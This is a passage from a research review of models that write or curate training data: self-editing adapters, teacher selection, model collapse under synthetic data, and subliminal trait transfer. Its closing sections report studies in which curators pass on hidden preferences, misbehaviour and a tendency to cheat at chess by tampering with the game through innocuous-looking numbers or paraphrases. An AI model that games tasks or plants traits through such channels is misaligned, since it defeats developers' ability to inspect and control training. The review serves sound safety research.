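| PaST-style, student only | 34.6 | 41.4 |
| Separate adapters, sequential | 38.0 | 47.6 |
| Separate adapters, simultaneous | 44.2 | 47.8 |

The sequential version led the SEAL-style baseline by 4.8 points in domain and 3.3 out of domain, and the simultaneous version led it by 11.0 and 3.5. The sequential version led the PaST-style baseline by 3.4 points in domain and 6.2 out of domain, and the simultaneous version led it by 9.6 and 6.4. All of these leads were statistically significant except the sequential version's 3.4-point in-domain lead over the PaST-style baseline.

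The researchers chose each method's best point by its test scores, which matters most for the smaller leads. Out of domain, the SEAL-style baseline scored highest at the end of training, while the sequential version peaked earlier and then fell to 44.9, finishing only 0.6 points ahead of the baseline. The simultaneous version finished at 47.2, still 2.9 points ahead.

The advantage was also smaller with Google's Gemma-4-E2B model. In domain, the sequential version scored 27.0, the SEAL-style baseline 25.6 and the simultaneous version 24.9. Both versions with separate adapters led out of domain, but the sequential version's leads over the SEAL-style baseline were not statistically significant.

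The baseline also differs from SEAL as published in that it learns through GRPO instead of imitating the best self-edits, and answers prepared questions instead of listing implications. More importantly, its shared adapter trains only on the curator's reward, while the separate adapters each train on their own reward. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from separating the weights and how much from training the student on its own reward. Testing a shared adapter trained on both rewards would have separated these two effects.

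### How much comes from training the student

Other experiments trained only one role, for six passes. The table gives scores at the end of training. The last row pairs the curator from the simultaneous run with the original model, which had the memory but no student adapter.

| What was trained | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither role | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| Curator only | 24.2 | 39.7 |
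| Student only | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| Both, sequential | 36.9 | 44.9 |
| Both, simultaneous | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Simultaneous curator with the untrained student | 40.4 | 48.0 |

Training the student alone, as in the PaST-style baseline, produced about four fifths of the sequential version's gain, so by this measure a trained curator adds two or three points. The baseline trained in 2.5 hours, while the sequential version took 35.8 hours, more than 33 of them for the curator's updates.

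The last row complicates that reading, because with the curator from the simultaneous run, the untrained student did slightly better out of domain than the trained one and kept most of the in-domain gain. A curator trained alone did much worse, and its results varied widely from one pass to the next. Training alongside an improving student evidently produced a better curator, whose data helped even a student that hadn't been trained that way.

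The two kinds of training may partly fix the same fault, which is that the student doesn't finish its answers within the limit. Early in the simultaneous run, the student's average reward was −0.86. Since a finished answer earns at least 0 and an unfinished one −2, at least 43% of the answers must have been unfinished or empty. In the last pass the average was about 0.40, so at most 20% were. A student can learn to finish in time from its own reward, or from a memory built on short, complete answers. The same limit applied during testing, which probably also explains why the original model scored only 42.5 out of domain when given the whole document, less than the trained versions scored without it. With a more generous limit, all the gains might have been smaller.

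### PaST and the skill of using new knowledge

The original PaST experiments also suggest that a better student can matter as much as better data. Tang, Wang and Zhang first fine-tuned a model on some documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning to answer questions about them. Subtracting the weights before the second stage from the weights after it gives a "skill vector",

$$v = \theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}.$$

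They then fine-tuned the original model on different documents and added $v$ to the result. This can work if learning facts and learning to use them change the weights in different directions. In a test with five long documents, the similarity between the two changes was close to zero in almost every layer.

They used SEAL's SQuAD task and trained Qwen2.5-7B on implications that the untrained model had written. In the two larger tests, they trained on all the passages together. The table compares the results with figures from the later version of SEAL's paper.

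| Method | One passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 58.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| PaST | 56.9% | 58.7% | 49.2% |

With one passage, the skill vector added 17.2 points without any change to the data, more than twice the gain from SEAL's training. With 200 passages, its lead over SEAL was only half a point, and GPT-4.1's data did slightly better. Tang and colleagues suggest that the main limit may be the model's ability to use its knowledge, but the larger tests support this much less clearly. The skill may also consist partly of answering SQuAD-style questions, which PaST trains directly and SEAL does not.

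The skill carried over to other material. After learning to use film-related software tools, a model succeeded on 32.2% of tasks in 20 other categories with the skill vector, compared with 21.9% without it. A developer could therefore train the student's side once and reuse it for new documents, much as a separate curator can be reused for new students.

### Shared weights with both rewards

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested shared weights with both rewards, but on a different task. A writer role produces requests that require calls to software functions, and a student role has to produce the right calls. The writer's reward is highest for valid tasks that the student solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Both roles start as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the scores are average accuracies on five tests.

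| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 24.85% |
| Both roles trained in the same weights | 30.42% |
| Separate weights, writer left untrained | 41.65% |
| Separate weights, both roles trained | 47.84% |

Sharing the weights lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. Accuracy was even lower than with a separate writer that was never trained, so sharing the weights lost far more than training the writer gained. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates. The writer has to explore many kinds of request, while the student has to produce exact function calls, and improving one may undo progress on the other. The accuracies fit this explanation but don't test it.

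This is the strongest result in favour of separation, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task. Absolute Zero also trains both roles in the same weights, and its 7-billion-parameter model still improved considerably. Larger models may have more capacity for both roles. Writing a puzzle and solving it may also have more in common than inventing a set of functions and calling them correctly.

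### Should the curator stay fixed?

In the same experiments, leaving the separate writer untrained lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Other work on paired problem writers and solvers had similar results. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports consistently worse results with a frozen writer across models and tests. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a student that practised on a fixed writer's search questions soon earned about 90% of the possible reward and had little left to learn from them. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), training the writer also helped, though leaving the solver untrained was among the most harmful changes.

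In these comparisons, the curator is frozen before it has learned anything, so they show that training a curator is worthwhile, but not that a trained curator must keep changing. The last row of the ablation table is better evidence on that question, because a curator that had finished training wrote useful data for a student it had not trained with. The small trained explainers also stayed fixed while they taught new students.

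Whether a separate curator is better probably depends on how long the student will train. A fixed curator of practice problems runs out of suitably difficult ones as the student improves, but there is no obvious reason why a curator that explains documents would become outdated after a few hundred documents. Long pretraining runs are more like the practice-problem case, which is why MATES kept refitting its selector.

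### When the strongest teacher produces the weakest student

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) shows how choosing the strongest available model as a separate curator can fail. In September 2026, the AllSpark team changed the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents so that models could not answer questions about them from memory. They collected about 9,600 questions and had three large models answer them. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on each model's reasoning and answers. The scores are from CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply the rules and facts in a long document.

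| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning, in tokens | Student's median reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7% | – | 3,026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, but its student was the weakest, practically tied with GLM-5.2's. The students matched the length of their teachers' reasoning much more closely than they matched their teachers' skill. Kimi-K3 can solve a problem with brief reasoning, but a weaker model that is equally brief leaves out checks it needs. In one task, the students had to play a grumpy neighbour who refuses to answer personal questions. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed that a question about a spare screw was partly personal. Qwen3.8's student reasoned for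 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one and recognised that the question was partly personal.

The teachers differed in more than reasoning length, since the best one also came from the student's own model family. The disadvantage of a poorly matched teacher partly disappeared after reinforcement learning on the same questions. The students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 then scored 24.5% and 24.6%, but they still differed on a companion test about everyday situations, scoring 9.1% and 13.8%.

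These teachers had no training as curators, so the experiment shows only that a teacher's skill at a task is a poor predictor of how well it teaches that task. The earlier experiments with teachers trained to solve mathematics problems support the same conclusion.

### Wording that the student finds familiar

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, looked for a way to choose a teacher without training a student on each candidate's data. They had six models solve the same 1,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of solutions. The students' average accuracy ranged from 14.5% with GPT-OSS-120B to 43.6% with QwQ-32B. It was only 14.7% with Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer model from the same family as the student, so a teacher from the same family can still be a poor match.

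Jin and colleagues then asked each teacher to rephrase a problem in its own words, and measured the untrained student's loss on the first 100 tokens. Students did better with teachers whose rephrasings gave a lower average loss. Jin and colleagues argue that a student can concentrate on the solution if it doesn't also have to adjust to unfamiliar language.

The student's loss on the first tokens of the teachers' actual reasoning did not usefully predict student accuracy. The rank correlation between the two, based on the published figures, is about −0.09. The paper's explanation is that an unfamiliar step in a solution may be what the student needs to learn, so choosing the most predictable reasoning would remove the most valuable parts. The finding rests on six teachers and one student, and a measure can fit so few cases by chance.

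### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

The best teacher may also differ from one question to the next. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, trained a small model, called a router, to choose among 15 to 19 teachers for each prompt. Their method, PerSyn, scores a teacher's response as

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,\ell,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the response and $\ell$ is the average log-probability that the student gives to its tokens. For instructions, $q$ comes from a reward model, and for mathematics it is 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both terms are on a common scale across the teachers.

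Every teacher answered the same 2,500 prompts, and the router learned to predict from the prompt alone which of two teachers would score higher. If it gives teachers A and B the values $o_A$ and $o_B$, the predicted probability that B is better is $\sigma(o_B - o_A)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. For the remaining prompts, only the teacher the router chooses writes a response. With 20 teachers and 100,000 prompts, this takes 147,500 responses instead of two million.

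The table gives averages over six tests of instruction following, truthfulness, general ability and mathematics. For the middle column, an earlier method chose one teacher for all prompts by weighing quality against compatibility with the student.

| Student | Strongest teacher | One well-matched teacher | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.8 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
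| Gemma-2-2B | 28.5 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

PerSyn beat the strongest teacher by 2.7 to 5.6 points. In four of the five cases, most of the gain came from finding one suitable teacher, and choosing a teacher separately for each prompt added 0.9 to 1.8 points. PerSyn also led in instruction tuning for student models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested.

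Removing quality from the score hurt more than removing the student's log-probability. This fits Jin and colleagues' result that solutions the student finds easy to predict are not necessarily good training examples. Strong teachers remained useful for hard questions. The router sent few mathematics prompts to models that reason at length, but Zhang and colleagues found that a strong model with shorter reasoning answered only 7.4% of those prompts correctly.

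One of the router's choices supports the case for self-curation. When the student was Qwen2.5-3B, the router assigned more instruction prompts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, than to the 7B, 14B or 32B versions. A model that writes its own training data also has the advantage of producing text that is familiar to it. But it has no equivalent of a stronger teacher for questions beyond its ability, unless it receives solutions or other outside information, as the curator in *RoDeL* does when it reads the document.

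### Comparisons that nobody has made here

None of these papers trains a large curator and a self-updating student on the same task with equal computation. In *RoDeL*, a larger model could write for a smaller one because the curator's answers reach the memory as text, but the experiments use the same base model for both roles. PerSyn and the CL-bench study use different models as teachers but don't train them to teach. It is therefore unknown whether the benefit of training a curator adds to the benefit of using a stronger or better-matched model.

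The largest gap in the evidence is in pretraining, where none of these papers compares the two approaches. PaST's test with 2,067 short passages comes closest, but it used a model that had already finished pretraining. At the start of pretraining, a model can't write usable text or judge other text, so another model has to curate at first. Even Self-Improving Pretraining relies on a separate judge.

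A fair comparison could start both approaches from the same partly trained model and give them the same number of training tokens and the same total compute, including the compute used to train the curator. It would also have to account for the number of models being trained, because a developer can spread the compute for one separate curator across several models, while each self-updating model has to learn to curate for itself.

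## Does training on machine-written text harm the student?

When a curator writes training data, the student learns from machine-written text, and a model that updates itself does so repeatedly. In 2023 and 2024, several groups warned that this could ruin later models, an outcome they called *model collapse*. Large pretraining experiments have since found that a moderate share of such text usually helps. The warnings mostly concern many generations of models trained on one another's output, while the pretraining experiments cover only one.

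### How a rare word disappears

Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 sentences, and that only one contains the word "seiche", a standing wave in a lake. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the word. The chance that none of them does is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the word is missing from the new sentences and the next model trains only on them, neither that model nor any later one can write it. Over ten generations, the chance of losing the word rises to about 84%. A word that starts in ten sentences will almost certainly survive the first generation, but it has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations.

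The models in this example learn perfectly, so the loss comes from sampling alone. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Real networks add other errors, because they may be too small to represent the data or may fit it badly. They can also give some probability to a word they have never seen, which slows its disappearance. But they also give some probability to nonsense, and the next model trains on the nonsense they produce.

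### The 2024 experiments and the first reply

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each model wrote continuations of the training passages, and the next model trained on those continuations. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. They generated text by searching for highly likely continuations, which probably removed rare wording faster than random sampling would have.

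Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't delete their old data whenever they train a new model. They pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and those from all earlier generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting dataset but not the value of human writing.

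A simple linear model explains the difference. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, it adds the same amount of random error every time, and after $n$ generations the squared error is $n$ times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$. The total is then

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

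After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if new synthetic data replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if it is added to the earlier data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result to other statistical models. Even if the dataset grows with each generation, the error rises without limit when all of the data is synthetic, reaching about 2.9 times the original after ten generations.

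Keeping the original data ensures that "seiche" stays in the corpus, but its share can keep shrinking. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar with a model that generated faces. When trained on accumulated data, it still varied major features but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

### Why the dispute continued

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, answered that mixing in real data does not fix the problem. They studied linear regression on a mixture in which a share $p$ of the data is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. As the dataset grows, the error caused by the mismatch approaches

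$$p^2 \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the error that would remain with synthetic data alone. Because this error never reaches zero, they conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that more data eventually stops helping. But at 1%, the remaining error is only a ten-thousandth of $\Delta$, and at 30% it is 9%. Whether that matters depends on how wrong the synthetic data is. The theory also assumes that the real data already matches the test perfectly, whereas web pages contain menus, spam and broken text that nobody wants a model to reproduce.

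Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

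Schaeffer, who also worked on that reply, and his colleagues argue that a catastrophic loss of performance is unlikely if developers keep their real data. In a model like the one with 1,000 sentences, the number of generations until every sentence is identical grows with the size of the dataset, so with web-sized data it would be in the trillions. Rare cases can disappear much sooner, and Schaeffer and his colleagues expect to lose some, though they can't say how many.

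Later papers have qualified both positions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can keep the error bounded and still leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves for a range of statistical settings that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data comes from a stable source. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable without real data and possible even when only a small share of the data is synthetic.

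Developers may find it more useful to know how likely a particular loss is within a few generations. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to forecast the chance that coverage of rare cases will fall below a chosen level.

### What share helped in pretraining

Four studies tested synthetic text in pretraining on a larger scale. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models at Meta. *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rewriting web pages for the AI company Hugging Face. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute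 and Data Constraints*, counted the compute used for rewriting when they looked for the best share of synthetic text.

| Study | Student size (parameters) | Training tokens | Best share of rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.1 to 3 billion | up to 200 billion | about 30% |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1 to 8 billion | 180 billion to 1 trillion | 40% in the main comparison |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 0.5 to 6.2 billion | 21 billion | 60% to 80% |
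| Roberts and colleagues, largest run | 22 billion | about 75 billion | 32% |

The effect of synthetic text depended heavily on its type. Kang and colleagues compared rewritten web pages with "textbooks" that a model wrote from little more than a topic. With a large training budget, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no faster than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse, and for small models and budgets the best share of textbooks in the mixture was often below 5%. A model writing a textbook has to supply the facts and much of the variety that a rewriter takes from the page. The web text was unfiltered, which made it easier to improve on.

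In *BeyondWeb*, too, some of the gain from rewritten text may be due to filtering. Adding 40% rewritten text raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter student from 56.6% to 63.7%, but the rewrites came from carefully selected pages, while the comparison student trained on a web collection with little filtering.

Niklaus and colleagues turned pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems. Students trained only on tutorials averaged 12.3 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 14.3 when half the text was original. Students trained only on mathematics problems averaged 15.2, compared with 15.3 for the half-original mix. Adding original text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense, where ReWire's and RePro's rewrites had also lowered scores.

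Niklaus and colleagues' best share of machine-written text, 60% to 80%, is about twice Kang and colleagues' 30%, and the tests probably explain much of the gap. Kang and colleagues measured how well a student predicts ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which ask questions. Roberts and colleagues also found that the best share depended on the test, within a single set of experiments. It was 32% for predicting varied text in the largest run, but 100% for mathematics and code. Their original corpus, a collection of educational web pages, contained little good code, while the rewriter had trained on a lot of it.

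The best share of rewritten text also rose with the compute budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. One reason is that rewriting a page takes the same compute whatever the student's size, so it adds relatively little to the compute needed to train a large student. With 32% rewritten text, the 22-billion-parameter student needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte of test text, compared with 1.061 when it trained on original text alone (lower is better). About a third of that improvement came from program code, and most of the rest came from social media and mixed web collections. The gain was tiny on Wikipedia, and there was none on the English web pages of C4.

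Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic about large students. They estimate how much fresh text a set of paraphrases is worth. If a developer adds $r$ tokens of paraphrases for every original token, the benefit equals that of

$$R^*\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)$$

fresh tokens per original token, which can never exceed $R^*$. With 20 original tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives an $R^*$ of about 0.7 for a 600-million-parameter student and about 0.03 for one with 7 billion. Unlimited paraphrasing would therefore be worth only 3% more data for the larger student. But the largest student they trained had 600 million parameters, and Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter student did benefit. The two results may both be right for their own data, because rewrites help most where the original corpus is weak.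 When Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM instead, the rewrites helped less.

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that, in continued pretraining on Portuguese, a 1.1-billion-parameter student did about as well with unedited low-quality text as with rewritten high-quality text. Rewriting sometimes lowered general knowledge scores, possibly because it distorted facts.

### Does a larger rewriter help?

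Above a modest size, larger rewriters rarely produced better training text. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter produced better text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter rewriter brought no further gain and made one kind of rewrite worse. *BeyondWeb* reports little improvement above 3 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues found little above 1 billion. Complicated instructions may need a larger model. *Recycling the Web* (2025) introduced ReWire for a 70-billion-parameter rewriter. When Niklaus and colleagues used its prompt with smaller models, they got better results from one with 4 billion parameters than from one with 1 billion.

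A rewriter that follows instructions more reliably can produce worse training data. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematics problems with solutions, Qwen3 1.7B always supplied both parts, while SmolLM2 1.7B gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Students still learned more from SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts from Qwen3 opened with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity template collapse, and it can happen in a single generation. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, so variety may not fully explain its advantage.

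A student can also become better than its rewriter. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter student predicted text better than its 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, although its training took a tenth as much compute. This result is less surprising because the student was 13 times larger.

Their second experiment is more relevant to models that curate their own training data. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens, used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to briefly teach it to rewrite, and had it rewrite the same 5 billion tokens. They then trained a new student of the same size on the originals and the rewrites. This student beat the best student trained on repeated original text at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% when the compute budget was enough for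 three passes over the data to 71% when it was enough for 24. The rewriter had very little outside knowledge to pass on, so most of the benefit probably came from seeing the same facts in different forms. The experiment stopped after one generation, so it doesn't show what would happen if the student rewrote the data for a successor.

### What checking can and cannot fix

The simplest theories of collapse assume that every generated text goes into the next training set. In practice, a developer can discard some of it. If a share $q$ of the texts is correct, and a checker accepts a share $a$ of the correct ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted texts that are correct is

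$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

If 60% of a writer model's answers are correct, a checker that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones raises the share of correct answers to 87% among those it accepts. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer and also accepts 90% of the wrong answers, the share stays at 60%, however many answers it checks. Using a model to check its own answers, or those of a closely related model, carries this risk, as does R-Zero's majority vote.

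Checking synthetic data can still be very effective. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training with an imperfect checker in linear regression, and finds that the benefit depends on the checker's bias and strictness and on how much data the model generates.

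A small example shows why a checker's bias matters over several rounds. A model should output 10, but its outputs scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 1. A checker keeps only outputs between 9 and 11, and the next model centres its outputs on the average of those, with the same standard deviation. The centre moves from 12 to about 10.5, then to 10.1, and continues towards 10. If the checker is biased and keeps outputs between 10 and 12, the centre moves from 12 to about 11.3, then to 11.1, and settles at 11. Both checkers bring this model closer to 10 in the early rounds, but the biased one would move a model that started at 10.5 away from 10, towards 11.

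A test with independently known answers, such as the program outputs in Absolute Zero, adds information that the writer doesn't have. A grounded reward also detects text that looks correct but teaches nothing. However, it depends only on what the test measures. If no question requires the word "seiche", a curator loses no reward when the word disappears from the data. A checker can't restore the word, because it only accepts or rejects what the writer produces, and one that prefers typical text may reject the few remaining examples. Preserving rare cases therefore requires original data that contains them or a test that covers them.

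### Fixed prompts and trained curators

The rewriters in all four pretraining studies worked from fixed prompts, and none learned from a student's results, so the best shares of synthetic text in those studies may not apply to a trained curator. Training could raise the best share by improving the text's content, or lower it if the text became more uniform, as happened when problem writers were rewarded for difficulty. The findings about the rewriter's size may not apply either, because they show what a larger model adds without such training.

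The closest comparison is RePro, whose rewards included faithfulness to the source. Nearly two thirds of the RePro rewrites that passed the quality classifier came from pages that had originally failed it, compared with 31% when an untrained, prompted model did the rewriting. Yu and Xiong also found that training only on RePro's best rewrites gave better results than training only on the best original pages, whereas rewritten pages alone had no such advantage in Kang and colleagues' study. Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for this difference, because RePro's rewrites had passed a quality filter. Combining them with original pages still worked best. Yu and Xiong did not test a second generation of rewriters trained on the first generation's text.

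## Can a curator pass on traits that nobody sees in the data?

A student can pick up a preference or habit of the model that wrote its data, even if the data never mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained this way chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

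Program code and step-by-step mathematics carried preferences too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a curator to misbehave across many subjects, and the numbers it generated passed on the misbehaviour even after the researchers removed those with negative associations. The effect depended on the curator and the model trained on its data having the same starting model. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pass the preference to a Qwen model.

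### Why the starting model matters

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0 shows how this can happen. The model's answer to a question about numbers is $a + b$, and its liking for owls is $b$. The curator and the student start as copies of this model. Setting the curator's $b$ to 1 makes it like owls and also changes its answer about numbers to 1. When the student trains to give that answer, gradient descent raises its $a$ and $b$ equally, to 0.5 each. The student acquires half the curator's liking for owls without training on any examples about owls. A student of another design might compute the number as $a + c$ and use $b$ only for owls. It would learn the same answer, but its $b$ would stay at 0.

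Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarize it, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the curator moves the student's weights towards the curator's, whatever the data are about. For squared error, the argument is short. If the curator's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\delta$, its output on an input $x$ differs by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One step changes the student's weights by $\eta J(x)^\top J(x)\delta$, and the overlap of this change with $\delta$ is

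$$\eta\,\|J(x)\delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative for any $x$, so restricting the data to harmless subjects doesn't reverse the direction. But the overlap may be tiny, and the theorem covers only one small step. It also doesn't determine which behaviours change as the weights move, or rule out transfer between models with different starting points.

### Which traits pass

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a direction in the model's internal activity. The researchers measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts that activity on average, which gives a steering vector. Adding the vector to an ordinary model can produce the preference without the instruction. Students trained on the curator's numbers learned a closely aligned vector, and when the researchers removed the original vector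 from the curator while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. The vectors also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would pass to the student. Four of the vectors never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed.

More complicated traits can also pass. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a curator to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they found reached 48.8%. In another experiment, the curator answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on numbers it generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

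They also steered a curator to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win was to tamper with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from other curators. These students learned from the curator's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text alone. The letter-counting students trained on ordinary text, like most students in earlier sections.

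Transfer is also unreliable. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the original findings, but one of the models it tested showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect peaks at a medium LoRA rank and disappears when every weight is trained. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) observed the effect in a model with 160 million parameters when every weight was trained.

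### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested how much a curator and a student must have in common for a preference to pass between them. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or the order of their pretraining data. Each curator preferred one animal and wrote numbers to train many students, using different training settings. The table shows how many students chose that animal with a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain among those students.

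| Curator and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

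The results in every row exceed what chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting model. But it is far weaker without one, and the medians leave out the many students that showed no clear effect. A few pairs of different models still produced large gains, including one of 61 points.

Students often learn well from text they find familiar, as noted earlier, but a curator's other traits also pass most easily when it closely matches the student. The match is closest when a model writes for itself, as in SEAL, or for another copy of its base model, as in SOAR. A curator from another family reduces the risk of passing on these traits, though its text may suit the student less well.

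### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested whether faithful paraphrasing stops a model from passing on a trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then asked it to paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, this student chose it 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral copy. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

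The copy that preferred dolphins then paraphrased sentences that insulted them. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Since the content was negative about dolphins, the trait must have passed through the choice of words.

A rewrite could therefore receive all of RePro's faithfulness rewards and still carry a trait of the rewriter in its wording. But RePro's rewriters and students did not start from the same model, so any such effect would probably be much smaller than in Gisler and colleagues' experiment.

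### When someone intends the effect

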